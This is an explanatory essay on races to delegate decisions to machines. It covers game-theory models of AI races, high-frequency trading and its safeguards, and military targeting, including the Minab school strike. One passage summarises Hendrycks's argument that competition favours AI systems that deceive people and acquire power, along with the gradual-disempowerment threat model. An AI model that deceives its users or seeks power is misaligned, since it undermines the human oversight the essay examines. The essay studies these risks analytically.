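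Leaders of AI companies describe their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements don't commit their companies to anything, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same.

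In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. If the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop, but only if the rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

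Better monitoring does not always help the rivals. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival go first. So when trust is moderate, slightly faster monitoring can destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately, and only much faster monitoring restores it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms can race without limit or keep to the pace of safety research. At low risk, only racing lasts. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and at high risk the firms no longer race without limit. The toy game goes through the same stages as r rises. With a first-mover gain of 0.5 and a loss of 3, it ends in delegation when r is below 1.5, in either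 delegation or restraint between 1.5 and 4, and in restraint above 4. More dangerous technology can therefore make cooperation easier, if the rivals recognise the danger.

### How much do rivals know, and who cuts corners?

The published models are about how fast developers move or how much safety they give up to win, and none is specifically about human reviewers. Human review also lowers risk but sacrifices some performance, so the models' results apply to it, though only roughly.

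*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of zero. "Enmity" (e) measures how much the teams mind losing to a rival. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

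Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) increases, and rises as skill matters more relative to risk-taking (μ).

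Applying the paper's formulas with μ = 2 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. Inspections might therefore seem to be a bad idea, because they give rivals information about each other.

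The effect of making capabilities public depends heavily on whether the rival with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors add luck to the model, so that a small lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. The race is then safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, because rivals who can see that they are far apart have less reason to compete. This does not hold when small leads are nearly decisive.

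Both models also concern knowledge of what rivals are able to do, whereas the assurance game depends on what they are actually doing. Knowing that a rival has kept its reviewers is reassuring in a way that knowing how fast it could go is not. An inspection could easily reveal both, though, which makes inspections difficult to design.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. This version is closer to the case of human review, since any army that delegates decisions to AI might start a war by accident. The shared risk makes the race more dangerous, because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. They illustrate the model with four historical cases, including the missile and space races, but one case for each combination of circumstances is too few to test it. The model's results also depend heavily on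 "decisiveness", which is very hard to measure before a race is over.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the rival most likely to cut corners is a hostile state that is slightly behind. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before cutting corners. The shared risk can therefore fall when a hostile and capable rival draws level, which is uncomfortable for a leader that wants to protect its lead.

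*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some support from an experiment in which people raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more right away but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that people's general attitude to risk would matter.

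They then looked for other patterns among 338 players. Players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker. The effect was borderline in one version of the analysis and not statistically significant in another. Copying an opponent's last move is what people would do in an assurance game, so the finding is encouraging for agreements. But it came from an exploratory search, and because players risked only their own winnings, the experiment did not test how people treat shared harm.

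*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two forces that the toy game calls g and r. Each AI company wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the paper's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common speed limit that is best for the three companies would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

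Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap if this change is made first. It closes less if the companies already have to bear the full danger of their own speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the racing risk is 75%, and 44% when the risk is 25%.

These percentages are only illustrative, as Gan acknowledges. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to race at that pace. The share attributed to the contest is therefore whatever the other forces leave unexplained. The more useful result is that the race would stop if all companies published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace by themselves. Real companies publish late and selectively,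 but the result again shows that an agreement could target g instead of safety.

All these models assume that racing does not make a given speed more dangerous, or does so only in a simple way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. Armed forces have a similar problem, since a commander who fields a new system every six months has little time to learn where it needs a reviewer. In the toy game, r would then rise as the race went on.

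### Meeting again

Rivals usually face this choice more than once. Suppose they play the original game, with payoffs of −1, 1, −6 and −4, every year, and that each keeps its reviewers as long as the other does. If either delegates, both delegate from then on.

A cheat gets 1 instead of −1 in the first year, a gain of 2. In every later year it gets −4 instead of −1, a loss of 3. Let d be how much a party values next year's payoff relative to this year's. A party does at least as well by staying honest if 2 is no more than 3d/(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.4. Most governments and companies care that much about next year, so the trap now looks easier to escape.

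The calculation assumes that the rival notices the cheating immediately. If it takes four years to notice, the cheat collects the extra 2 points four times before the punishment begins, and d has to be at least 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh also find, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities take longer to become visible.

Repetition also fails if one side can win outright in the first year. An army that wins the war by delegating, or a company that drives its rival out of business, doesn't have to fear retaliation the next year. Carrying out the threat also hurts the punisher, because it means returning to the race. A false alarm could end a good agreement, so a sensible agreement would include ways to investigate suspicions and forgive mistakes.

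Rivals can do better than threats alone by giving each other something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither state needs an outside enforcer as long as each values what it would stop receiving if it broke the deal.

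### Why more rivals make it harder

Extra rivals weaken restraint in several ways, and the simplest is that each party suffers less of the harm it causes. Suppose one party's delegation does 10 points of damage, shared equally among all the rivals. With two rivals, a party that delegates suffers 5 points, more than the 4 it would gain (s + g), so both keep their reviewers. With three, it suffers only 3.3 points, so it delegates, even though each party's machines are just as dangerous as before.

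This doesn't happen with every kind of harm. A nuclear war would be just as bad for each country no matter how many others it hit. In that case, each additional country that delegates decisions to AI adds to everyone's risk, so the group has more to lose from a race, but no single country has any more reason to hold back.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies the divided-harm argument to jobs. In the model, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but those workers then spend less on what all the firms sell. The firm keeps the whole saving and bears only its share of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group, even if it knows exactly what the others will do.

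In one example, an AI system does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay. Automating a task then saves the firm 70 cents for every dollar of wages and costs the industry 35 cents in sales. With the standard setting for how quickly automation gets harder, the firms as a group would do best by automating 35% of tasks. Two competing firms would each automate about 53%, seven would each automate 65%, and a very large number would approach 70%.

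An agreement among only some of the rivals solves only part of the problem. If five of the seven firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would cut back to 45%, but the two outsiders would stay at 65%. Gan similarly finds that when one AI company adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement will hold and that only a tax on automation can fix the problem.

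That conclusion is stronger than the model supports. The firms choose only once, so the model rules out the cooperation that repeated play can support. The paper argues, without modeling it, that automation is too hard for rivals to observe and reverse for such cooperation to work. The result also reverses if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, and firms then automate too little. The paper acknowledges that job losses have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible. It also measures welfare in money, and concedes that this understates what consumers gain when AI raises output and prices fall. Still, the basic arithmetic of bearing one-seventh of the damage doesn't depend on any of this, and it applies to accidents as well as to lost sales.

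Rivals also find it harder to trust one another in larger groups. In the assurance game above, a party needed to be 80% sure that its rival would not delegate. Suppose it is 95% sure of each rival, their choices are independent, and one delegating rival is enough to do it the full damage. The chance that none of them delegates is 81% with four rivals, which is just enough, but 77% with five, so the party delegates.

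In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams can make disaster less likely, though this is an exception even within that paper. It happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### Drift that nobody chooses

Treating the race as a game assumes that rivals decide to delegate to AI, but often nobody makes that decision. Waymo reduced its cars' requests for help because its fleet had grown, and reviewers with a long queue check less without anyone telling them to.

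Competition can also drive human review out of an industry even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose half of the business belongs to firms that keep their reviewers and grow by 5% a year, and half to firms that delegate and grow by 10%. After 20 years the delegating firms have 72% of the business. An accident that turns the public against the whole industry doesn't slow this shift, because it hurts both groups alike. Accidents slow it only when the harm falls mainly on the firms whose machines caused them.

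Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, extends this reasoning to the AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and variants that spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because developers try many versions, build new ones from the old and keep those that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and acquire power. A company that insists on a more scrupulous but slower system will tend to lose to a rival that doesn't.

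The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, and even a ruthless market may reward obedience, since few customers want a product that works against them. They agree that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. This is a good objection to the claim that competition will make AI selfish, but it gives less reason to expect human review to last, because people are happy to leave an obedient and reliable system alone.

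Rules can also change what competition selects for. Airlines have competed on cost for decades, yet large passenger jets still fly with two pilots because regulators require them. An airline that cut one of the pilots would lose its licence rather than outgrow its rivals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from individual firms to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system ever seeks power. The changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers may use their wealth to influence politics, which makes it easier for politicians to ignore voters. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. People might still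 formally approve many decisions but be less and less able to choose differently.

Critics can point out that people already hold power without being economically necessary. Pensioners vote, and shareholders control companies in which they do no work. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, people could also ask them for warnings about the drift and help organising against it. The argument made by Kulveit and his co-authors holds only if such help would come too late or competition would stop people acting on it, and they argue for this more than they demonstrate it. Countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent, since many of their governments are less answerable to citizens, although political scientists dispute how much of that is due to the oil.

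The theory is also hard to test, because a society that could still take decisions back from its machines would, for years, look much like one that could not. Organisations could partly test it by switching the systems off occasionally to see whether their staff can still do the work.

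## What happened when financial markets raced for speed?

Financial markets are the best-documented case of competition pushing people out of individual decisions. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Computers now handle almost all trades, and the fastest firms beat one another by millionths of a second.

Investors gained a lot at first from the move to electronic trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, note that costs fell as trading became electronic, but that most of the fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Firms kept getting faster anyway, and began measuring their speed in millionths of a second instead of thousandths. So there is good evidence that replacing people with machines saved investors money, but much less evidence that making the machines faster did.

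### How a stale price becomes a prize

The fastest firms compete at latency arbitrage, which is profiting from a price that is a fraction of a second out of date. The loser is usually a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the small gap between the two prices (the spread). Suppose a market maker is offering to sell shares at $50.00 on two exchanges, A and B.

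1. Heavy buying on Exchange A pushes the price there up to $50.05.
2. The market maker's offer on Exchange B still stands at $50.00. It is now stale.
3. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. Rival computers have seen the same price change and send orders to buy at $50.00.
4. Exchange B processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order comes first, the rival buys at $50.00 and can sell at about $50.05.

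The winner needs no secret information or forecast. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms watching, it loses the race nine times out of ten. It recovers its losses by charging ordinary investors more. If it loses five cents a share on 20 shares for every 100 it trades with them, it must charge them an extra cent a share to break even.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the design of the exchanges, which fill orders on a first come, first served basis. That rule did little harm when people shouted orders across a room. Computers apply it strictly, so one trader always wins, even when all the traders react equally quickly.

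They examined one such trade, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition only raised the speed needed to win the trade. The profit per trade stayed about the same, though competition would normally be expected to shrink it. The number of opportunities depended mostly on how volatile the market was, so the trade was worth more in volatile years, and about $75 million a year on average.

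In terms of the two-player game, these firms compete almost purely for position (g). A firm that upgrades alone takes profits from its rivals, but when they all upgrade, none is ahead and all have paid for the microwave links.

### Counting the races

For years nobody knew how much all this cost, because ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed. A race with one winner and five losers looks like a single trade. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three authors worked, used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues obtained 2.2 billion messages covering 43 trading days in 2015 and the 350 largest British companies. A single clock timestamped every message to within a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

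They counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same quote at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. A market maker trying to cancel its own quote counted as a participant.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
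| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Total prize money per year, UK shares | About £60 million |

The firms compete over such small time differences that random delays in the exchange's own computers sometimes determine who wins. In about 4% of races, these small delays let a firm win even though its message reached the exchange after the first loser's.

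The profits from races amount to a charge of 0.53 hundredths of a percent on all trading outside races, or £53 per million pounds traded. The average spread was just over three hundredths of a percent, so trading would be about 17% cheaper by that measure without the races. At the same rates, the profits across the world's stock markets would be about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how the researchers define a race. This global estimate extrapolates a long way from nine weeks of data from one country, though it also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. Aquilina and colleagues think the charge matters to large investors but not to ordinary savers.

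### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading did a different kind of damage, much of it to people who were not competing on speed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of the US regulators' findings. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time it used one algorithm, which aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

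High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, but these firms rarely hold much for long, and they soon began passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm responded to rising volume by selling faster, even though few real buyers were left. The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

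Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and began to recover, although the algorithm kept selling for another five minutes.

Some individual shares kept falling. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden drop so that staff could work out what was happening. Putting a human back in the loop was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many firms pulled back at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but sales at half price stood because they didn't meet the 60% cut-off.

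The five-second pause worked because it stopped everyone at once, whereas the firms' own pauses took buyers out of a market that was still running. Pausing can therefore make things worse if others carry on, which is a good argument for agreeing on pauses in advance. US regulators soon introduced such a pause for individual shares, stopping all trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

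It is less clear that the race for speed caused the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of every account trading these futures and found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before. They and the other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. An early draft of the study concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. The seller's choice to ignore price, which had nothing to do with the race for speed, looks like the bigger mistake.

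### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm itself suffered most of the damage, losing over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US market regulator, traced the loss to a defective function that Knight had left in its software since 2005 (SEC (2013)). Staff installed new code incorrectly, which set off the old function, and it could not detect when it had filled an order. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that pointed to the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

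A firm in this position has good reason to install safeguards without waiting for its rivals, since a check that compared outgoing orders with customers' orders would have cost far less than $460 million. Knight still didn't have one. Self-interest leads a firm to guard only against dangers it has noticed. A rule that regulators had adopted two years earlier also required such safeguards.

### A rule that every broker had to follow

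Some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Traders called this "naked access", and it appealed to fast traders because every check takes time. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It would place $720 million of orders in the two minutes it might take someone to notice.

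The Market Access Rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches any exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes. All five SEC commissioners voted for it in November 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*, and brokers had to comply by July 2011.

The SEC received 47 comment letters, and nearly all of them supported the rule's aim, though several asked for changes. A broker that introduced checks by itself would have given its fastest customers a reason to leave. Once every broker had to have them, those customers could no longer gain speed by switching. The rule came close to achieving what a verified agreement is supposed to achieve, but the brokers didn't have to negotiate it or trust one another.

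FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, confirms that the rule has effectively ended naked access. Getting brokers to run good checks has been harder. Knight's loss came more than a year after the deadline. It led to the first penalty under the rule, $12 million, which was less than 3% of that loss. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that inspectors were still finding firms without reasonable limits on their orders in 2026.

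Software runs the checks, and no person approves an order. People choose the limits and review the whole system at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify it. Green's proposal for government algorithms is similar in that people scrutinize the system, which doesn't slow each decision much. The rule did not end the race, since brokers can still compete to run the same checks faster.

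### Thirty-eight miles of cable

IEX, an American stock exchange, tried to reduce the advantage of speed. Since 2016, it has sent every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil, so IEX's software can detect signs that a price is about to move and reprice or cancel a stale quote while the sniper's order is still in the cable. The coil alone would do little for market makers, because it delays their cancellations as well.

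Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, recounts the fight over this design. IEX first used it for hidden orders, and in 2020 the SEC let IEX use it to protect publicly displayed ones. Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders, sued and lost in 2022. The SEC then allowed IEX to open an options exchange with a similar design. Citadel sued again, with three rival exchanges supporting it, and lost in May 2026.

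In the first case, IEX's best evidence was that 24% of its trading took place in the 0.007% of the day when its software detected an unstable price, which is less than two seconds of a normal trading session. In the second case, one market maker reported spending at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to snipers. Another, Volant Trading, had left the business because of the cost of the "arms race".

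Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Citadel's lawyer argued the design "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants". He had a point, since the software protects market makers' quotes from firms trying to trade against them, which lose out. Citadel also suggested that ordinary investors' orders might bunch up in the same microseconds and fail. It offered no evidence for this, but complained that the SEC had not checked the SEC's own database of trades. The court only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, so its ruling does not settle how much latency arbitrage there is in options.

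The new exchange opened on 2 October 2026, too recently to tell whether it has made options cheaper to trade. OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, puts IEX's share of US stock trading at just over 4%, up from the figure of about 3% given in the SEC's 2025 approval. A slower exchange can evidently survive among faster ones, because some traders choose it for the protection. But after ten years, about 96% of trading still happens elsewhere, and the races there continue.

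### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose removing the reward for being fastest. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and match them all at a single price.

A lead of ten microseconds would then help only if the news arrived in the last ten microseconds of an interval. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so that would happen about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, the market maker could cancel its stale quote before the auction. If it failed to, several snipers would bid for the same shares and push the price up towards its new level. The profit would go to whoever offered the best price, and a faster cable would be nearly worthless.

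In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would attract more standing orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. The end of the 2010 futures crash fits this idea, since the five-second pause was in effect one long batch that ended with an auction. But this is only one case, and the 17% saving was calculated from London data rather than measured on an exchange that used batching.

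Exchanges have a reason to avoid trying batch auctions. They earn more from selling data and fast connections than from trading fees, according to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish. An exchange that adopted batch auctions would make one of its main products much less valuable. The Market Access Rule met little opposition because it burdened all brokers about equally, while the speed bump and batch auctions take profits from particular firms, which have the money to oppose them.

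### How far the comparison goes

Rival states lack most of what made these remedies possible. The SEC could impose a rule on every broker, and Citadel had to accept the court's decision. Every order on an exchange passes through one computer that can delay, batch or stop it, but nobody has that kind of control over the timing of actions in a war. The exchanges also keep complete records, but researchers could not see the races until a regulator demanded the failed messages.

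Mistakes in markets are also unusually easy to undo. The exchanges cancelled 20,000 trades after the flash crash, but a missile strike can't be undone. IEX could also attract customers who preferred a slower market, while an army that slows down has no customers to attract and gives its opponents an advantage.

Some of the economics carries over. Budish and colleagues' proposal would remove the reward for being first without slowing the machines, which corresponds to lowering g in the two-player game. It is much less obvious whether anything in a military contest could serve the same purpose as the auction.

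None of the three remedies put people back into individual trades. IEX's delay is hundreds of times too short for a person to react, and even a tenth of a second would not be enough to read an order. Some firms did switch to trading by hand during the flash crash, but volume had risen almost tenfold, and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares they normally traded.

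## How strong is the pressure on armed forces?

The pressure to delegate is overwhelming in a few military tasks and slight in others, because the delay from human review matters only when the situation changes faster than a person can review it. But armed forces have sometimes dropped human checks even on slower tasks.

### Where seconds matter

The times in this table are rough and mostly follow from typical speeds and distances.

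| Task | Time available | What waiting for a person puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring in a dogfight | Under a second | The aircraft |
| Stopping a rocket fired at a tank from 200 metres | About a second | The tank |
| Finishing a drone attack after jamming cuts the link | A few seconds | The attack |
| Stopping missiles fired at a ship | 30 to 90 seconds | The ship |
| Answering a reported nuclear attack | 10 to 30 minutes | Missiles in silos, but not submarines at sea |
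| Choosing a fixed target, such as a building | Days or more | Usually nothing |

The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the waves from a ship's radar until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile then arrives in about 90 seconds, and at three times that speed in about 30. An officer might be able to approve one interceptor in that time, but probably not a dozen. Letting a machine decide when to fire carries limited risk here, since it fires only at things heading for the ship. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, points out that it can still mistake an airliner for a missile.

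The foundation thinks people are unavoidably out of the loop in cyber defence too, because the attacker's software acts at machine speed. Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects AI to be adopted faster in cyberwarfare than in any other kind of fighting, because there are no ships or fuel to wait for.

In air combat, a person can decide beforehand which aircraft to attack and let AI do the flying. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has pitted AI agents against experienced pilots in simulated dogfights. The AI can put a simulated F-16 through turns that no human body could withstand, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026). Anyone who had to approve each turn would lose. But choosing targets beforehand stops working if hundreds of aircraft meet at once and keep changing targets, which is how Scharre imagines swarms fighting in a few decades.

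### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best place to look for competitive pressure, because both sides jam each other's drones and adapt quickly. Even so, Scharre said in late 2025 that people were still flying most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front by remote control. The Lowy Institute's article, written a year later, describes both sides as rapidly deploying drones "powered by autonomous AI". The two accounts are compatible, because a person may fly an "autonomous" drone remotely until the last few seconds of its flight.

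In terminal guidance, the pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed. The drone's software keeps the target in view and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. As an invented example, suppose that jamming interrupts six out of ten attacks on the final approach, and that without the software those six miss and the other four hit. Software that can finish half of the interrupted attacks raises the number of hits from four to seven. Reported hit rates are hard to trust, since armies have reasons to hide the real figures and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate them.

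An army would be foolish to refuse an increase from four hits to seven. But the pilot in this example still chooses the target, so under US policy the drone is semi-autonomous and counts as having a human in the loop. Jamming has created strong pressure to delegate steering, but much less pressure to delegate the choice of target.

The pressure would grow if jammers cut the link before the pilot had found a target, because the drone would then have to search by itself or turn back. But both sides also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits where the drone can go but lets the pilot stay in control.

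Drones also seem to have helped defenders more than attackers on land. Scharre described front lines that barely move, partly because drones spot any force gathering for an assault. If defenders keep this advantage, an army risks less by keeping human reviewers, even if it decides a little more slowly than its enemy. Swarms that attack from many directions at once could shift the advantage to attackers.

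### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest test so far of AI in choosing targets. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the first 24 hours the US-Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's Supreme Leader. After a month the total was 13,000, or about 400 a day after the first day.

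These strikes did not win the war. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, considers the campaign another failure in the long history of trying to win wars by bombing, this time with AI. The war shows that an army can choose targets very quickly and still not achieve its aims, but it does not prove that fast targeting is useless, because nobody can say how a slower campaign would have gone.

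On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline goes further than the officials, who named AI as one of several causes.

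The AI's role is still disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had mostly worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

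These accounts could all be true. If Maven recommended the school from old data and an officer approved it without looking further, the software worked as designed and a human was in the loop, but the review was nominal. The Pentagon has been slow to establish what happened. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off ordering a routine check of the intelligence behind the strike. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished in late October.

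Competition explains very little of this. Nothing suggests that Iran was choosing targets faster than the United States, which helped choose the day the war began. A school does not move, so analysts could have checked it before then. If getting a fresh image and a second opinion takes two hours per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Some targets can't be checked that early, such as a leader who will be in a building for only an hour, but they must be a small share of the 13,000.

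Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This may well catch stale data, and it takes almost no time. It is also another software check, much like Waymo's response to its backlog.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made strikes more accurate or less harmful, and Maven's supporters have not supplied evidence for their claim that AI makes bombing more precise. The Lowy Institute's article credits Maven with making targeting decisions ten times faster without any sacrifice of judgement. The rise in deaths that Shabibi reports does not prove that Maven was the cause, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

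### Nuclear launch and Stanislav Petrov

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes. A government that expects to lose its missiles in their silos has a reason to decide quickly, but a government with submarines hidden at sea can respond days after the attack, so it loses very little by leaving the decision to people.

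Nuclear commanders also face what Scharre calls the "always/never dilemma". Their weapons must always work when someone with authority orders a launch, and must never be used otherwise. Delegation might help with the first requirement, for example if an attack kills the leaders, but it makes the second harder to guarantee.

Scharre doubts that anyone could show that an AI warning system was reliable. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a warning system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents sent in worthless information. A careful officer reviewing the computer's estimate would have had no way to tell that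 it was based on bad data.

Petrov's decision in 1983 not to report a false alarm is weak evidence of how well people distinguish real attacks from false ones. It is only one case, and an officer who dismissed every alarm would have done the same that night. If Petrov had reported the alarm, his superiors might have doubted it themselves. People tell his story because he was right, and nobody has a full list of the times when officers passed on a false alarm or nearly ignored a real danger.

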